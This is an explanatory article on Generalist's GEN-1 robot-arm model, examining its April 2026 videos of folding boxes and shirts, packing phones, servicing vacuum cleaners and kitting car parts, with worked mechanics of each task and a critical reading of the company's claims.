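# The GEN-1 robot demonstrations: folding boxes and laundry, packing phones, servicing vacuum cleaners and kitting car parts

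## What Generalist released in April 2026

GEN-1 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robot arms. The American company Generalist released it on 2 April 2026 with videos of paired arms doing manual tasks, including folding cardboard boxes and T-shirts, packing phones, servicing robot vacuum cleaners and putting car parts into kits. Industrial robots have repeated precise motions in tightly controlled surroundings since the early 1960s. People still do most manual tasks like those in the videos, because cloth and card bend, small parts slip, and the next item is rarely in exactly the same place as the last. Roboticists call the skill dexterous manipulation, which means handling objects through controlled contact, including regrasping, turning and inserting them. They call objects that change shape when handled, such as shirts, deformable objects.

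Generalist says that GEN-1 has begun to "master" simple tasks, by which it means combining reliability, speed and improvisation. The company built the model, picked the tasks, counted the successes and published the footage. Only early-access partners could use the model from the first day, and anyone else had to write to the company and ask for access. Outsiders therefore know GEN-1 mostly from Generalist's own account.

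Press reports differ by a day on when Generalist announced GEN-1. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), published on Friday 3 April, places the announcement "yesterday", which would be 2 April. SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026), published on Monday 6 April, gives the debut as Friday, which would be 3 April. The earlier date is more likely, because The Robot Report was already covering the release as the previous day's news on 3 April.

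### The company

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andy Barry founded Generalist in 2024. Florence is the chief executive, Zeng the chief scientist and Barry the chief technology officer. Barry says in the video profile *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI* that he and Florence knew each other from Russ Tedrake's robotics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Florence later worked with Zeng at Google DeepMind. In *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*, Dotson (2026) credits Florence with contributing to two well-known robot models there, PaLM-E and RT-2. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which engineers make by adding movement outputs to a model that has already learned from images and text.

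Barry worked at Boston Dynamics on Spot, the four-legged robot, and helped to teach it to open doors. In Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), an interview from shortly after the GEN-1 release, he says he is still proud of that behaviour, but that engineers had to hard-code a separate controller for each section of it. He then left robotics for the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, where he applied machine learning to gene delivery. By his account, the founders had known since about 2018 how to record human handwork cheaply, with a device that a person holds or wears, but did not know what to do with the recordings. The success of large language models gave them the idea of collecting far more recordings and training one big model on all of them. They spent most of the company's first year collecting data, and built robots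 mainly to check that the recordings were good enough to transfer to a machine. The staff is now split between San Mateo, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts.

The venture firm boldstart says in *GeneralistAI* that it led Generalist's first funding round jointly with the chip-maker Nvidia. As an investor, boldstart has an interest in the company's reputation. Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026) reports that Generalist raised $140 million in 2025 at a valuation of $440 million. On 4 June 2026, two months after the GEN-1 release, the company announced that it had raised another $400 million. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) puts the new valuation at $2 billion. That figure includes the money raised, so investors valued the company at about $1.6 billion before the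 investment. Radical Ventures led the round, and Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions invested again.

Generalist's funding announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, cited GEN-1's reliability and speed as signs that the company's models were crossing into "commercial viability". So the April figures also served to attract capital and customers. They may still be accurate, but their promotional role is a good reason to ask how the company arrived at each of them.

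GEN-1 was the second model in a series. Generalist had shown early robot videos in a research preview and had announced GEN-0 in November 2025. According to its blog, the company also gave a live demonstration at Nvidia's GTC conference between GEN-0 and GEN-1. Barry calls this the company's first live demonstration in public. GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026.

### The videos and their labels

The April post centres on six long runs. In one, which lasts more than an hour, the arms do kitting, which means gathering a set of different parts, in this case car parts, into one tray or box. In the others, they fold T-shirts, service robot vacuum cleaners, pack blocks, fold boxes and put phones into cases. Generalist gives the length of these five runs as counts of consecutive repetitions, from 86 shirts to over 1,800 blocks.

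Shorter clips accompany the runs. Some show single tasks at normal speed, and two show GEN-0 and GEN-1 side by side, packing phones and folding boxes. In others, the robot has to recover after a washer slips in its gripper or a piece of cloth ends up in a heap. The team caused some of these problems deliberately. Barry says he was holding the camera while they knocked a washer about with a hockey stick.

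Three labels recur on this footage, and each supports a narrower conclusion than a casual viewer might draw.

"Fully autonomous" means that nobody is steering the arms. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person controls the robot remotely, often to record training examples for it. The two can look the same on film, so viewers may need the label to tell them apart. Generalist's *Research Preview* defines full autonomy as a neural network controlling the robot in real time, turning sensor data into movements. Engineers still chose each task and trained the model for it beforehand, using about an hour of robot data per task, according to the company.

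"Without intervention" means that no person corrected or reset the robot during the run. The robot could still have made mistakes, such as dropping a washer, and recovered from them by itself. The phrase also doesn't cover how each new shirt came within the robot's reach, and Generalist does not explain in its written account who or what brought it there.

Clips labeled "1x" run in real time, so a viewer can judge how fast the arms move, where they hesitate and how they hold things. The long runs play at 50 times real speed, so an hour of kitting goes by in 72 seconds. At an ordinary thirty frames a second, each frame stands for about 1.7 seconds of work, long enough for a small fumble to fall between two frames. The fast footage is therefore evidence of endurance but poor evidence of how cleanly the arms worked. Only the real-time clips can show that, and they cover a few repetitions that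 the company selected.

### The robots

The robots are ordinary arms that Generalist buys from other manufacturers. Forbes describes "a pair of disembodied arms with crablike pincers at the end", and Barry calls the arrangement "two arms at a desk". Barry reasons that a standard arm can already do the work when a person teleoperates it, so the joints and motors must be good enough and the control is missing. The founders wanted to take risks only on the control.

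The research preview names two of the arms, the Flexiv Rizon 4 and the UR5 from Universal Robots. They have seven and six degrees of freedom respectively, that is, independent ways of moving. Six is the minimum for placing a gripper at any position and angle within reach; the seventh lets the elbow shift while the gripper stays put. The company has kept on mixing brands. Mitchell (2026), in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*, describes a trade show in June 2026 where its models folded boxes with Universal Robots arms at one end of the hall and serviced vacuum cleaners with Flexiv arms at the other. (Mitchell is a venture investor in robotics.)

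Generalist makes its own grippers to match the hand-held recorders, or "data hands", that people use to collect its training data. Samantha Castellanos, the founding mechanical engineer, told Mitchell that the gripper has a single degree of freedom, which opens and closes it. A person can turn a phone over with the fingers of one hand, but a robot with a two-finger gripper has to move its whole arm, push the phone against the table or pass it to the other gripper. Much of the difficulty of the six tasks comes from this limitation. The April robots used two-finger grippers, but in July 2026 the company extended GEN-1 to other hands and tools, including five-fingered hands and tongs, as its *towards machines with a thousand hands* describes.

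The robots in the demonstrations were not humanoids, and in August 2026 Castellanos said, "We haven't run on a humanoid yet." Barry does mention one video of a "semi-humanoid" that moves around, and says the models still work when the robot is on wheels. The narrator of *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI* talks of Generalist "enabling humanoids".

Elite Robots (2026), a supplier of cobots (arms for use close to people), said in a press release from Shanghai on 21 July that its arms had supported data collection and validation for GEN-1. The company links its arms to the block and box runs, which it calls "flawless". The release is a supplier's advertisement, with a picture and data taken from Generalist's own post, so it adds no independent check on the results.

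In the release, Elite Robots quotes a repeatability of ±0.02 millimetres, which is how closely an arm returns to a position it has visited before. It doesn't measure whether the controller sent the arm to the right position. The release also gives a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, about eleven years of continuous running. That figure covers only breakdowns of the arm and excludes task errors such as a badly folded box.

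### From camera images to movements

Engineers usually program a robot by writing down where its arm should go and when. GEN-1 instead uses a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs movement commands. In the research preview, Generalist gives the output rate as 100 hertz, or one command every hundredth of a second. In the GEN-1 post, the company refers only to actions "in real-time", but its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives the 100 hertz rate for the later model.

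The robot folds a shirt roughly as follows. Cameras record the cloth and the grippers, and sensors in the arms report the position of each joint. The network turns these readings into a short movement, perhaps a few centimetres to the left with the pincer closing, and the motors carry it out. By then the cloth has shifted, so the network uses new images to produce the next movement. It may not need new images for each of the hundred commands it sends every second, because GEN-1.5 produces trajectories, which are sequences of commands, and one pass through the network may cover several commands.

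Engineers call this closed-loop control, meaning that each movement depends on what the sensors show now. The opposite is to replay a fixed path, which works well as long as every part is exactly where the path assumes. People use closed-loop control without noticing. Generalist's *physical commonsense* gives the example of taking a book from a tightly packed shelf, where the hand nudges the book sideways to make room for the fingers, or slides it to the edge before lifting.

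Training sets the network's parameters. The network receives a recorded moment of handwork and predicts the next movement, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to bring its predictions closer to the recorded movements. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* measures the remaining error as ‖a* − â‖², where a* is the recorded movement and â the predicted one. A low error does not guarantee that the robot will fold a shirt successfully, because small deviations can add up over a long task. Generalist also tests its models on real robots.

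Training has two stages, starting with broad pretraining before the model is trained for a particular task or robot. GEN-1 was pretrained on half a million hours of physical activity, recorded mostly from people's hands. Post-training then adapts the model to a particular task and robot. A large, broadly pretrained network that can be adapted in this way to many uses is called a foundation model, and Generalist adds the word "embodied" when the data and purpose are physical. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT are trained in the same two stages on text, and Florence draws on that parallel when he tells Forbes that robotics is nearing its "ChatGPT moment".

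About 99% of GEN-1's parameters started from scratch in the first stage of training, according to Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026), whereas a VLA would have inherited most of them from a model of images and text. Generalist also says in the release that "system" describes GEN-1 more accurately than "model", because its performance also depends on the software that runs the network.

The recoveries in the clips require more than closed-loop control. If a hockey stick knocks a washer askew, the next camera image will show it, whereas a robot on a fixed path would carry on regardless. But the network still has to produce a useful movement for a washer at an odd angle, in a position that may not appear in the hour of training for that task. Generalist attributes this movement to pretraining, which included recordings of people fumbling and catching other objects.

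## Folding boxes and T-shirts, packing phones and servicing vacuum cleaners

Generalist doesn't list the steps of the tasks in its April videos, but most of the difficulty lies in those steps, especially when one object touches another. A modern robot arm easily carries an object through empty air. Control is harder when a finger touches a shirt, a flap enters a slot or a phone touches the wall of its case, because friction, stiffness and small position errors then determine what moves next. So it helps to treat each task as a sequence of contacts, and to ask what the robot grips and where, what has to move, and what completes the task. The company's captions give only some of these details. Much of the rest follows from the shape of the objects, since a carton's flaps can close in only a few orders and a phone can enter a tight case at only a few angles.

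### Packing blocks

The block task is the simplest. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter that examined the release, classifies it as pick-and-place, which means lifting an object and putting it down somewhere else. Generalist says the robot packs the blocks, while Elite Robots says it stacks them, so the final arrangement is slightly unclear from the written descriptions.

The gripper opens around a block, closes, lifts, carries, lowers and opens again. A block is rigid, so six numbers describe its position and orientation, three for each. If it lies flat on a table, three numbers are enough, two for its place on the surface and one for the direction it faces. Those three numbers locate every corner, including the ones no camera can see.

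Gripping a block also corrects some of the robot's errors. Suppose the block is 4 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm. The block can lie up to 2 cm to either side of where the robot aims, and the fingers will still straddle it. As they close, they push it towards the middle and turn its faces parallel to their own. This reduces the uncertainty about where the block is, at least in the direction in which the fingers close.

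Packing blocks takes more care than dropping them into a bin, because the last block in a row has to fit the gap left by the others, and the fingers need room beside it. The likely failures are a finger clipping a neighbouring block, a block landing on its edge, or the gripper closing on nothing. Training can cause that last failure. Barry told Automated that Generalist had accidentally taught robots to miss an object before picking it up, because the people recording the examples had sometimes missed and tried again.

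Still, unlike a block, which is unchanged after 1,800 repetitions, card can crease, stretch or stick, and a mistake is more likely to make the next attempt harder.

### Folding boxes

A carton starts as a flat sheet with creases pressed into it. The pressing crushes the card along a line, so that the sheet bends there before it bends anywhere else. Each crease then acts as a hinge with a spring in it. A simple model is

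M = k(φ − φ₀),

where φ is the angle of the fold, φ₀ the angle at which the flap comes to rest when nobody touches it, k the stiffness of the crease and M the turning force with which the flap pushes back. In a fresh sheet φ₀ is close to zero. Folding damages some fibres and shifts φ₀, but seldom all the way: a flap that the robot bends to 90° might relax to 50° when the gripper lets go. The robot must either keep holding the flap or trap it behind another panel.

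This makes the order of the folds important. In a common type of box with a tuck-in lid, the side walls come up first. Small flaps at the corners turn inwards, and the front wall closes over them to hold them in place. The lid comes down last, and a tab along its edge slides behind the front wall. If a corner flap is still outside when the front wall closes, the robot has to reopen the wall and redo that part.

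A person folding a box can pin several panels at once with different fingers. The April robots had two grippers that only opened and closed, so one arm had to keep the half-built box in shape while the other folded. If a third panel needed holding, the robot had to leave it until later or push it with the side of a finger. In some cartons, such as cereal packets, the four walls form a closed ring that can lean into a parallelogram until an end flap locks it. If a wall 5 cm high leans by 1 cm, it is 11° off upright, and the slot for the next tab has moved with it.

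The tab itself is easy to bend the wrong way. Push a strip of card by its far end and it bows sideways instead of going in. Engineers estimate the push at which this happens with Euler's buckling formula,

F = π²EI/L², with I = bt³/12,

where E is the stiffness of the material, b the width of the strip, t its thickness and L the free length between the grip and the tip. Take card 0.5 mm thick and 7 cm wide, with a typical stiffness of 3 gigapascals. If the robot holds it 10 cm from the tip, it buckles at about 2.2 newtons, the weight of a 220-gram object. If the robot holds it 3 cm from the tip, it withstands about 24 newtons. A grip near the tip is therefore much safer, but it puts the fingers in the way of the slot. The robot has to let go just before the tab is home and finish with a push.

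The job is done when the last tab is in place and the box keeps its shape unaided. For its speed comparison, Generalist starts timing when the robot first touches the flat sheet to fold it, so the time spent fetching the sheet isn't counted. Mistakes that leave a mark on the card matter most. A crease in the wrong place acts as a hinge, and the panel will tend to bend there on every later attempt. The robot can therefore retry a bad fold only a limited number of times, whereas it can pick up a dropped block indefinitely.

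### Folding T-shirts

Generalist's robots fold clothes partly because visitors kept asking for it, according to Barry. Roboticists have long liked laundry as a test.

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a shirt also changes shape, so describing it takes thousands. Marking a point every centimetre on the front and back of a T-shirt 70 cm long and 50 cm wide gives about 7,000 points, each with three coordinates, or about 21,000 numbers in total. A camera can't measure most of them. In a crumpled shirt, the hem may lie under a sleeve, the sleeve may be inside out, and two very different arrangements of the hidden cloth can look the same from above.

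Cloth also transmits a pull well but a push hardly at all. A sheet of carton card slid over the edge of a table stays roughly level for some distance, while soft T-shirt cloth droops within a few centimetres. The robot therefore can't push the far side of a shirt into place from the near side. It has to grip the part that should move, or something beyond it, and drag.

Two arms make this much easier. A shirt held at one point hangs in a bundle of folds, but two grips on the same edge, with a little tension between them, pull that edge into a straight line whose position the robot controls. A photograph in The Robot Report shows two arms working on the shirt together. A usual sequence is to pull the shirt flat, fold each side and sleeve towards the middle, then bring the hem up towards the collar and perhaps fold once more. In each fold, the grippers lift an edge, move it in an arc over the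 fold line and lay it down.

A centimetre of error in a fold usually does no harm, though a crooked first fold makes the later ones crooked too. The thinness of the fabric causes more trouble, because the robot has to pick up the right number of layers at every fold. The front and back of the shirt are each less than a millimetre thick and lie against each other, and from above it is hard to tell one layer from two. If the fingers pinch from above, they may take only the top layer, and the front then slides across the back, which stays on the table. If they scoop too low, they may pick up a layer from the previous fold.

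Barry says programmers struggled with such objects because they are "just tough to model". He was talking about threading cables, but he extended the point to flexible materials in general, which his team at Boston Dynamics never attempted on Spot because it didn't know how. A conventional program needs some description of the shirt before it can plan a movement, but a learned controller can skip most of this. The same next action, such as pulling a visible corner outwards, suits many different heaps, and the network only has to connect the picture with the action. Each pull also reduces the variety of shapes the robot has to handle. Flattened shirts look much alike, so the robot does the later folds under fairly uniform conditions.

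So a robot that receives every shirt already spread out has a far easier job than one that takes them from a laundry basket. Generalist doesn't say what state the 86 shirts in its long run started in, or how neat each fold had to be. It does say that the model recovers when large deformable objects end up in "very unexpected configurations", and Hofer (2026), in *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*, describes a clip in which the robot refolds a shirt that has shifted. This is evidence that the robot can recover from a disturbed start, but it comes from selected clips.

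*TWIRL #2* compares the run with work by Physical Intelligence, a company that is also trying to build one model for many robots and skills. Its model π0.6 had folded a mixture of items in a home that was new to it, and *TWIRL #2* calls that ability to cope with novelty "probably the more impressive thing at the moment". That seems fair, because folding trousers and towels in an unfamiliar room is closer to ordinary laundry than folding 86 T-shirts in a row, which tests whether a robot keeps working. Nobody has published results for both models on both kinds of test.

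### Packing phones

Generalist's April post says only that the robot packs a phone into a case. The company had shown a similar packing job in public the month before. Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* says that job was hard because the parts of the box fit together with tight tolerances, and it was "especially challenging" to avoid crumpling the paper and cardboard. The robot had to place things exactly and press them gently, two demands that conflict because of the geometry of a tight fit.

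Engineers study tight fits with a simplified problem that they call peg-in-hole. Let the hole be D wide and the peg d wide, so that the clearance is c = D − d. If the peg has gone in to a depth ℓ and leans by an angle θ, it touches both sides of the hole when

D = d cos θ + ℓ sin θ.

For small angles this gives θ ≈ c/ℓ. The deeper the peg, the less it may lean.

If a phone 8 mm thick slides end-first into a rigid slot 8.5 mm wide, the clearance is half a millimetre. With 10 mm of the phone inside, it can lean by almost 3° before it touches both walls. At 50 mm the limit is 0.6°, and at 140 mm, nearly the full length of the phone, it is 0.2°. If the robot holds the phone at a lean of 1°, the phone will enter the slot without resistance but stop after about 29 mm. The robot therefore has to keep straightening the phone all the way down.

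Once the phone touches the walls, friction can stop it, and pushing harder may not help. Jamming happens when the robot pushes off-centre or at a slant. As the robot pushes harder, the walls press back harder and friction rises in proportion, so the phone stays put until the robot pushes in a better direction. Wedging is harder to undo, because the phone is braced between two points on opposite walls and may stay stuck even after the robot stops pushing. This can happen while the phone's depth in the opening is less than roughly μd, where μ is the coefficient of friction and d is the width, so wide, shallow fits are the most likely to wedge. For example, with μ = 0.3, a drawer 60 cm wide can wedge during about its first 18 cm if someone pushes it in from one side. The robot can free a wedged phone by backing it out a little and starting again.

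When a phone has to lie flat in a close-fitting case or tray, a gripper holding it by its sides can't lower it all the way to the bottom, because fingertips several millimetres thick won't fit into a half-millimetre gap. The robot can instead lower one end into the tray, let go and press the other end down, as people do. This requires a tray slightly longer than the phone, because a phone 150 mm long and 8 mm thick measures 150.2 mm from the top edge at one end to the bottom edge at the other. If the tray is rigid and shorter than that, the phone has to go in level.

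The arms are precise enough for such work. Elite Robots says they return to a position to within ±0.02 mm, which is 25 times smaller than the clearance in the example. But the phone may have shifted by a millimetre in the gripper, and the case may have moved on the table. Vision corrects only some of this. If a camera's picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 60 cm of table, each pixel spans 0.6 mm, which is more than the clearance. People make the last fraction of a millimetre of adjustment by feel, letting an edge touch one wall and sliding it along until it drops in.

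A robot that does the same in a cardboard box can press only lightly before the card buckles. Suppose the arm and gripper together give way by 1 mm for every 5 newtons. If the robot aims 1 mm too deep, it presses with 5 newtons, more than twice the load that buckled the strip of card held 10 cm from its tip. The buckling load rises with the cube of thickness, so a leaflet 0.1 mm thick, with the same width and free length, buckles at 1/125 of the load of the 0.5 mm card. That is less than the weight of 2 grams. Hofer mentions another demonstration by the company, in which the robot slides banknotes into a wallet and the paper itself is the peg.

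An error in position therefore causes an error in force, and this task tolerates only small errors of either kind. Generalist doesn't say in its April post whether GEN-1 receives direct force readings or infers force from how the objects and joints move.

### Servicing robot vacuum cleaners

Generalist's April post never defines "servicing" a vacuum cleaner. The best description comes from a company speaker who narrates the robot at work in *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*. The robot removes pads from the vacuum cleaner, which requires the right amount of force, and uses both hands to spin the machine around while flipping it over. Elsewhere in the video, a speaker recalls wondering what would happen if somebody knocked the pad out of the robot's grip.

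On the published evidence, "servicing" a vacuum cleaner means removing its pads and turning it over, though the robots may take other steps that neither Mitchell nor the company describes. Mitchell writes that the robots "repair" the machines, but neither source mentions a fault they found or a part they mended, or says whether they fit fresh pads, clean anything or open the machine. Ordinary upkeep can involve much more. Ecovacs' *Dust Bin Removal, Cleaning, and Installation Guide* tells owners to switch off the power, take out the dustbin, open and empty it, remove the filter and put everything back, but nothing links those steps to the GEN-1 demonstration.

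Even those two actions are difficult. The pads are probably the mopping cloths that many of these machines carry underneath, which often attach with hook-and-loop fabric. Peeling such a pad from one edge takes much less force than pulling it straight off, because it loads only a narrow line of hooks at a time instead of all of them, but the robot must first get a fingertip under the edge. Peeling also pulls the whole machine along, so the other gripper has to hold the body still. When the last hooks release, the force drops abruptly, and an arm still pulling hard will jerk away with the pad.

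The vacuum cleaner's weight makes it hard to turn over. If the machine is 35 cm across, 10 cm high and 3.5 kg in mass, and a gripper lifts it by the rim, its weight acts 17.5 cm from the fingers and produces a turning force of about 6 newton-metres. Fingertips 2 cm wide that squeeze with 50 newtons can resist only about half a newton-metre, so one such gripper can't hold the machine level in the air. The robot needs a second grip, or it must leave one edge on the table and tip the machine over that edge.

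Tipping the machine takes a force of about 17 newtons at the start, only half its weight. The force needed decreases as the machine rises, and at a tilt of roughly 74° its centre of gravity passes over the edge on which it stands and it falls by itself. The lifting arm then has to lower it, or the other arm has to catch it on the far side. Because the rim is round, the machine also tends to roll sideways on the way up. The company speaker calls the movement "dynamic", which fits because the robot can't stop halfway to take another picture and plan again, as it can with a half-folded shirt.

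The same speaker says that nobody would try to program this task by traditional methods. The claim is promotional, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. A programmer would have to anticipate how each pad comes off and how each machine rolls, and write a response to each.

### What each task demands

| Demand | From most to least | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Phones, boxes, vacuum cleaners, blocks, T-shirts | A tight case may leave a fraction of a millimetre; a shirt forgives a centimetre |
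| Control of force | Vacuum cleaners, phones, boxes, T-shirts, blocks | The robot must manage several kilograms and a pad that lets go suddenly |
| Changing shape | T-shirts, boxes, vacuum cleaners, phones, blocks | Cloth can bend anywhere, card mostly along its creases |
| Number of steps | Boxes, phones, T-shirts, blocks | Each flap needs its own fold, in the right order |

These rankings are based on the mechanics of the tasks, and some tasks are nearly tied. Vacuum cleaners are missing from the last row because the published descriptions don't give the full sequence. *TWIRL #2* says that none of the tasks is "super complex", which is true of their length, since each is a short job that starts over with the next item. But even a short sequence can fail if one contact is missing. Barry describes a different task, stuffing a hose into a foam pad, in which the robot needed one extra action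 that wasn't in the original recordings.

Generalist's tests offer a partial check on the order. The company trained a version of GEN-0 on three of the tasks without pretraining. It succeeded in 42% of attempts at packing phones, 13% at folding boxes and 2% at servicing vacuum cleaners. The vacuum cleaner was by far the hardest of the three, and the phone was the easiest despite its tight fit. With pretraining, GEN-0 did better on boxes than on phones. Three tasks are too few to establish why, but experience of bending and holding things may carry over from other manual work to card, while fitting a phone into a case with half a millimetre of clearance may have to be learned on that particular phone and case.

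## Kitting car parts and recovering from mistakes

In kitting, the robot handles different objects within a single job, whereas in the runs with blocks, boxes, shirts, phones and vacuum cleaners, it finishes one item and starts again on another like it. After sliding a steel washer into a slot, the robot may have to press in a soft rubber belt, and the kit is finished only when every part is in place.

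Car makers use kits because an assembly line often builds many versions of a car in mixed order, with different engines, trims and steering sides. Suppose a worker at one station fits five parts to each car, and every part comes in six versions. Keeping them all within reach takes 30 bins, and the worker has to find the right five each time. If a colleague elsewhere in the plant puts those five parts in a tray that arrives with the car, the station needs only the tray. If the tray has a shaped recess for each part, a missing part is also obvious. But people now handle every part twice, once to fill the tray and once to fit the part. Filling trays adds nothing to the car, so manufacturers have good reason to want a machine to do it. Firms also pack kits for sale, such as repair sets, and Generalist doesn't say which kind its demonstration copies.

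### How small failures add up

Let pᵢ be the chance that step i goes right once all the steps before it have gone right. The chance of a complete kit is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a kit takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, the probability of a correct kit is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so nearly one kit in ten has a fault. With twenty steps, the probability falls to 0.818. To fill 99% of its ten-step kits correctly, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.9% at every step, or one failure in a thousand attempts.

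Even 99% success per step is harder to reach with a kit than with a row of blocks. Washers and belts need different grips, and a part that sticks out of its recess can block the next one. The robot also has to work out which step comes next, though the full slots in the tray show how far the job has got. *Fabrica* (2025), a paper on a two-armed robot that assembles objects from several parts, also treats long sequences with a lot of contact as a major difficulty. Its system plans the assembly order, grips and arm movements in advance, and designs fixtures to match. Generalist describes no separate planner of this kind for GEN-1.

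Recovery changes the arithmetic. If the robot rescues a share r of its slips, its chance of getting through a step rises from p to

p + (1 − p)r.

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9 this is 0.999, and the success rate for the ten-step kit rises from 90.4% to 99.0%. Recovering from nine in ten slips improves the success rate as much as making a tenth as many slips. Barry made a similar point in his interview with Automated, saying that people's accuracy is unremarkable but "if they mispick, they just pick again." Someone who misses one grab in ten and has three tries fails all three once in a thousand times, if each try is as likely to work as the last.

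Repeating a failed grab often doesn't work. A washer stuck in a corner is no easier to pick up on the third try, so a robot that has missed it twice will probably miss again. Turning the washer, moving it or using the other hand helps more, and the GEN-1 recoveries that attracted attention are of this kind.

### What goes into the tray

Generalist has not published a parts list. The best-documented part is a washer. Barry says the team taught the robot to pick it up with one hand and put it on a shelf, then pick it up with the other hand and put it into a slot. The shelf presumably lets the robot change its grip. A two-finger gripper can't roll a washer between its fingertips, so if the first hand picks it up at the wrong angle for the slot, the other hand has to pick it up again.

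Suppose the washer is 20 mm across and 2 mm thick, and the slot is 3 mm wide. As with the phone in its case, the deeper the washer goes, the less it can be out of line with the slot. Because the washer is round, only about 9 mm of its width is inside the slot at a depth of 1 mm, and it can be almost 7° out of line. Halfway in, the full 20 mm is inside and the limit falls below 3°.

 

The slot in the GEN-1 demonstration may be foam, though Generalist doesn't name the material. Generalist had earlier described a robot running GEN-0 that caught a slipping washer and nudged it twice into a tight foam slot. Foam gives more than steel, so a washer can still go in at a slightly wrong angle. But friction with the foam can also stop the washer before it is fully in, which may be why one push wasn't enough.

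The belt poses a different problem because it can change shape but not length. If it is a closed loop 300 mm long, it relaxes into a circle about 95 mm across. A square recess with the same perimeter has 75 mm sides, so the belt is 20 mm too wide for it but doesn't reach into the corners. Pressing in one side makes the belt bulge somewhere else. When dgellow shared the footage on the forum Hacker News in *Introducing GEN-1*, one viewer asked whether the robot had a map of where the belt should go, or worked out for itself that the belt would bend to fit. Florence and a member of his staff replied to other comments there but didn't answer this question.

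The hose that Barry's robot had to stuff into a foam pad may be the same part. The original recordings lacked the necessary movement, so he spent about two hours repeating only that movement and trained a model overnight. The next day, the robot did it. He calls this "programming via data collection". Unlike in the recoveries, the pretrained model did not come up with the missing movement by itself.

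### Three ways to rescue a washer

Generalist lists three things the robot may do when something bumps the washer so far that the gripper no longer holds it properly.

The robot can set the washer down on a surface, where it lies flat and can no longer tilt, and then pick it up again. The robot needs a new camera image to find the washer before gripping it. This is the safest option, but it takes time, and a washer 2 mm thick is hard to pick up from a flat table because the fingertips have so little to hold.

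It can also change its grip by pushing the washer partway into the slit, which keeps the washer from falling while the gripper loosens, moves to a better angle and closes again. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity, which means using something outside the hand, such as a table edge or gravity, to move an object within the hand. People do this when they push a pen against a desk to slide it further into their fingers.

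The gripper may not even have to let go. Two round fingertip pads that press evenly on the washer resist twisting with a turning force of

τ = (4/3)μNa,

where μ is the coefficient of friction, N the squeeze and a the radius of each pad. With μ = 0.5, a squeeze of 10 newtons and pads of 4 mm radius, τ is about 27 newton-millimetres. If the slit pushes on the washer 10 mm from the fingertips, it takes 2.7 newtons to turn it. If the gripper relaxes to 2 newtons, about half a newton is enough. Too loose a grip lets the washer drop, and too tight a grip drives it into the slit at the wrong angle.

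Finally, the robot can use its other hand. Barry saw this while filming the hockey-stick shots. The washer sat askew in one gripper, the other gripper turned it in mid-air, and the first then put it into the slot. The second gripper served the same purpose as the slit, except that it was moving. When two stiff arms hold a small steel washer, any mismatch between their positions puts force on it, so at least one grip has to yield.

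A conventional programmer could code all three recoveries but, as with the vacuum cleaner, would have to foresee when the robot would need each one. Generalist calls the recoveries emergent, meaning they arose from training although nobody taught them explicitly.

### The bag and the untrained hand

There are two accounts of the robot handling plastic bags, and they may describe different events. In the Forbes account, the robot was opening bags on a conveyor belt and stuffing toy potted plants into them when one toy snagged halfway. The robot paused, grabbed the other side of the bag with its free arm, shook it until the toy slid down, and put the bag back on the belt. According to Forbes, nobody had programmed the robot to do any of that.

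Barry's story comes from the company's early tests of one of its first pretrained models. The team had taught the robot to pick up a bag with its left hand and shake it. On one attempt, it picked up the bag with its right hand, shook it and completed the task. Only the choice of hand was new. If both stories describe the same event, the Forbes version makes the robot sound more inventive than it was.

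Barry's version is better supported. Zeng was sure that somebody must have used the right hand while recording the task, but he spent the following week watching every minute of the recordings for that task and found no such case. This rules out simple copying from the task data, but not from the pretraining data, where people presumably pick up many things with their right hands. The behavior could also come from mirrored recordings, which engineers sometimes add to get more training data and which would make left-handed movements appear right-handed. Generalist has not said whether it uses them.

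### What would count as new

Generalist says the washer and cloth recoveries are "well outside the training distribution". The training distribution is the range of situations and movements in the recordings and how often each occurs. Whether a movement falls outside it depends on how closely one compares that movement with the recorded ones.

At the finest level, everything the robot does is new, because the pretraining recordings show people and contain no robot data. At the level of the task, a recovery is new if nobody performed it in the roughly one hour of robot data for kitting. The robot's recoveries are plausibly new in this sense, and that would already be useful. But "well outside" suggests the stronger claim that half a million hours of human handwork contain little like them. That seems less likely, because people who work with small parts routinely drop them, turn them against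 a table edge and pass them from hand to hand.

The company's earlier description supports the same explanation. It praised its recordings for capturing "reflexes, micro-corrections, and real-time recovery", and described the GEN-0 behaviours as doing "just a little more" than the task-specific data would lead one to expect. That claim is more modest than the one for GEN-1 and easier to believe. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, an investor in Generalist, also suspects that human slips and corrections in the data explain the later model's recoveries. The robots that learned to miss an object before grasping it are further evidence, since they had clearly learned a fumble and its correction together.

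Barry says the mid-air turn with the washer isn't in the data, but adds, "I can't prove it to you", because there is now too much data for Zeng to watch.

One possible proof is a search by movement instead of by eye. A network f would turn a few seconds of images and motion into a list of numbers, and the search would compute

d(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖,

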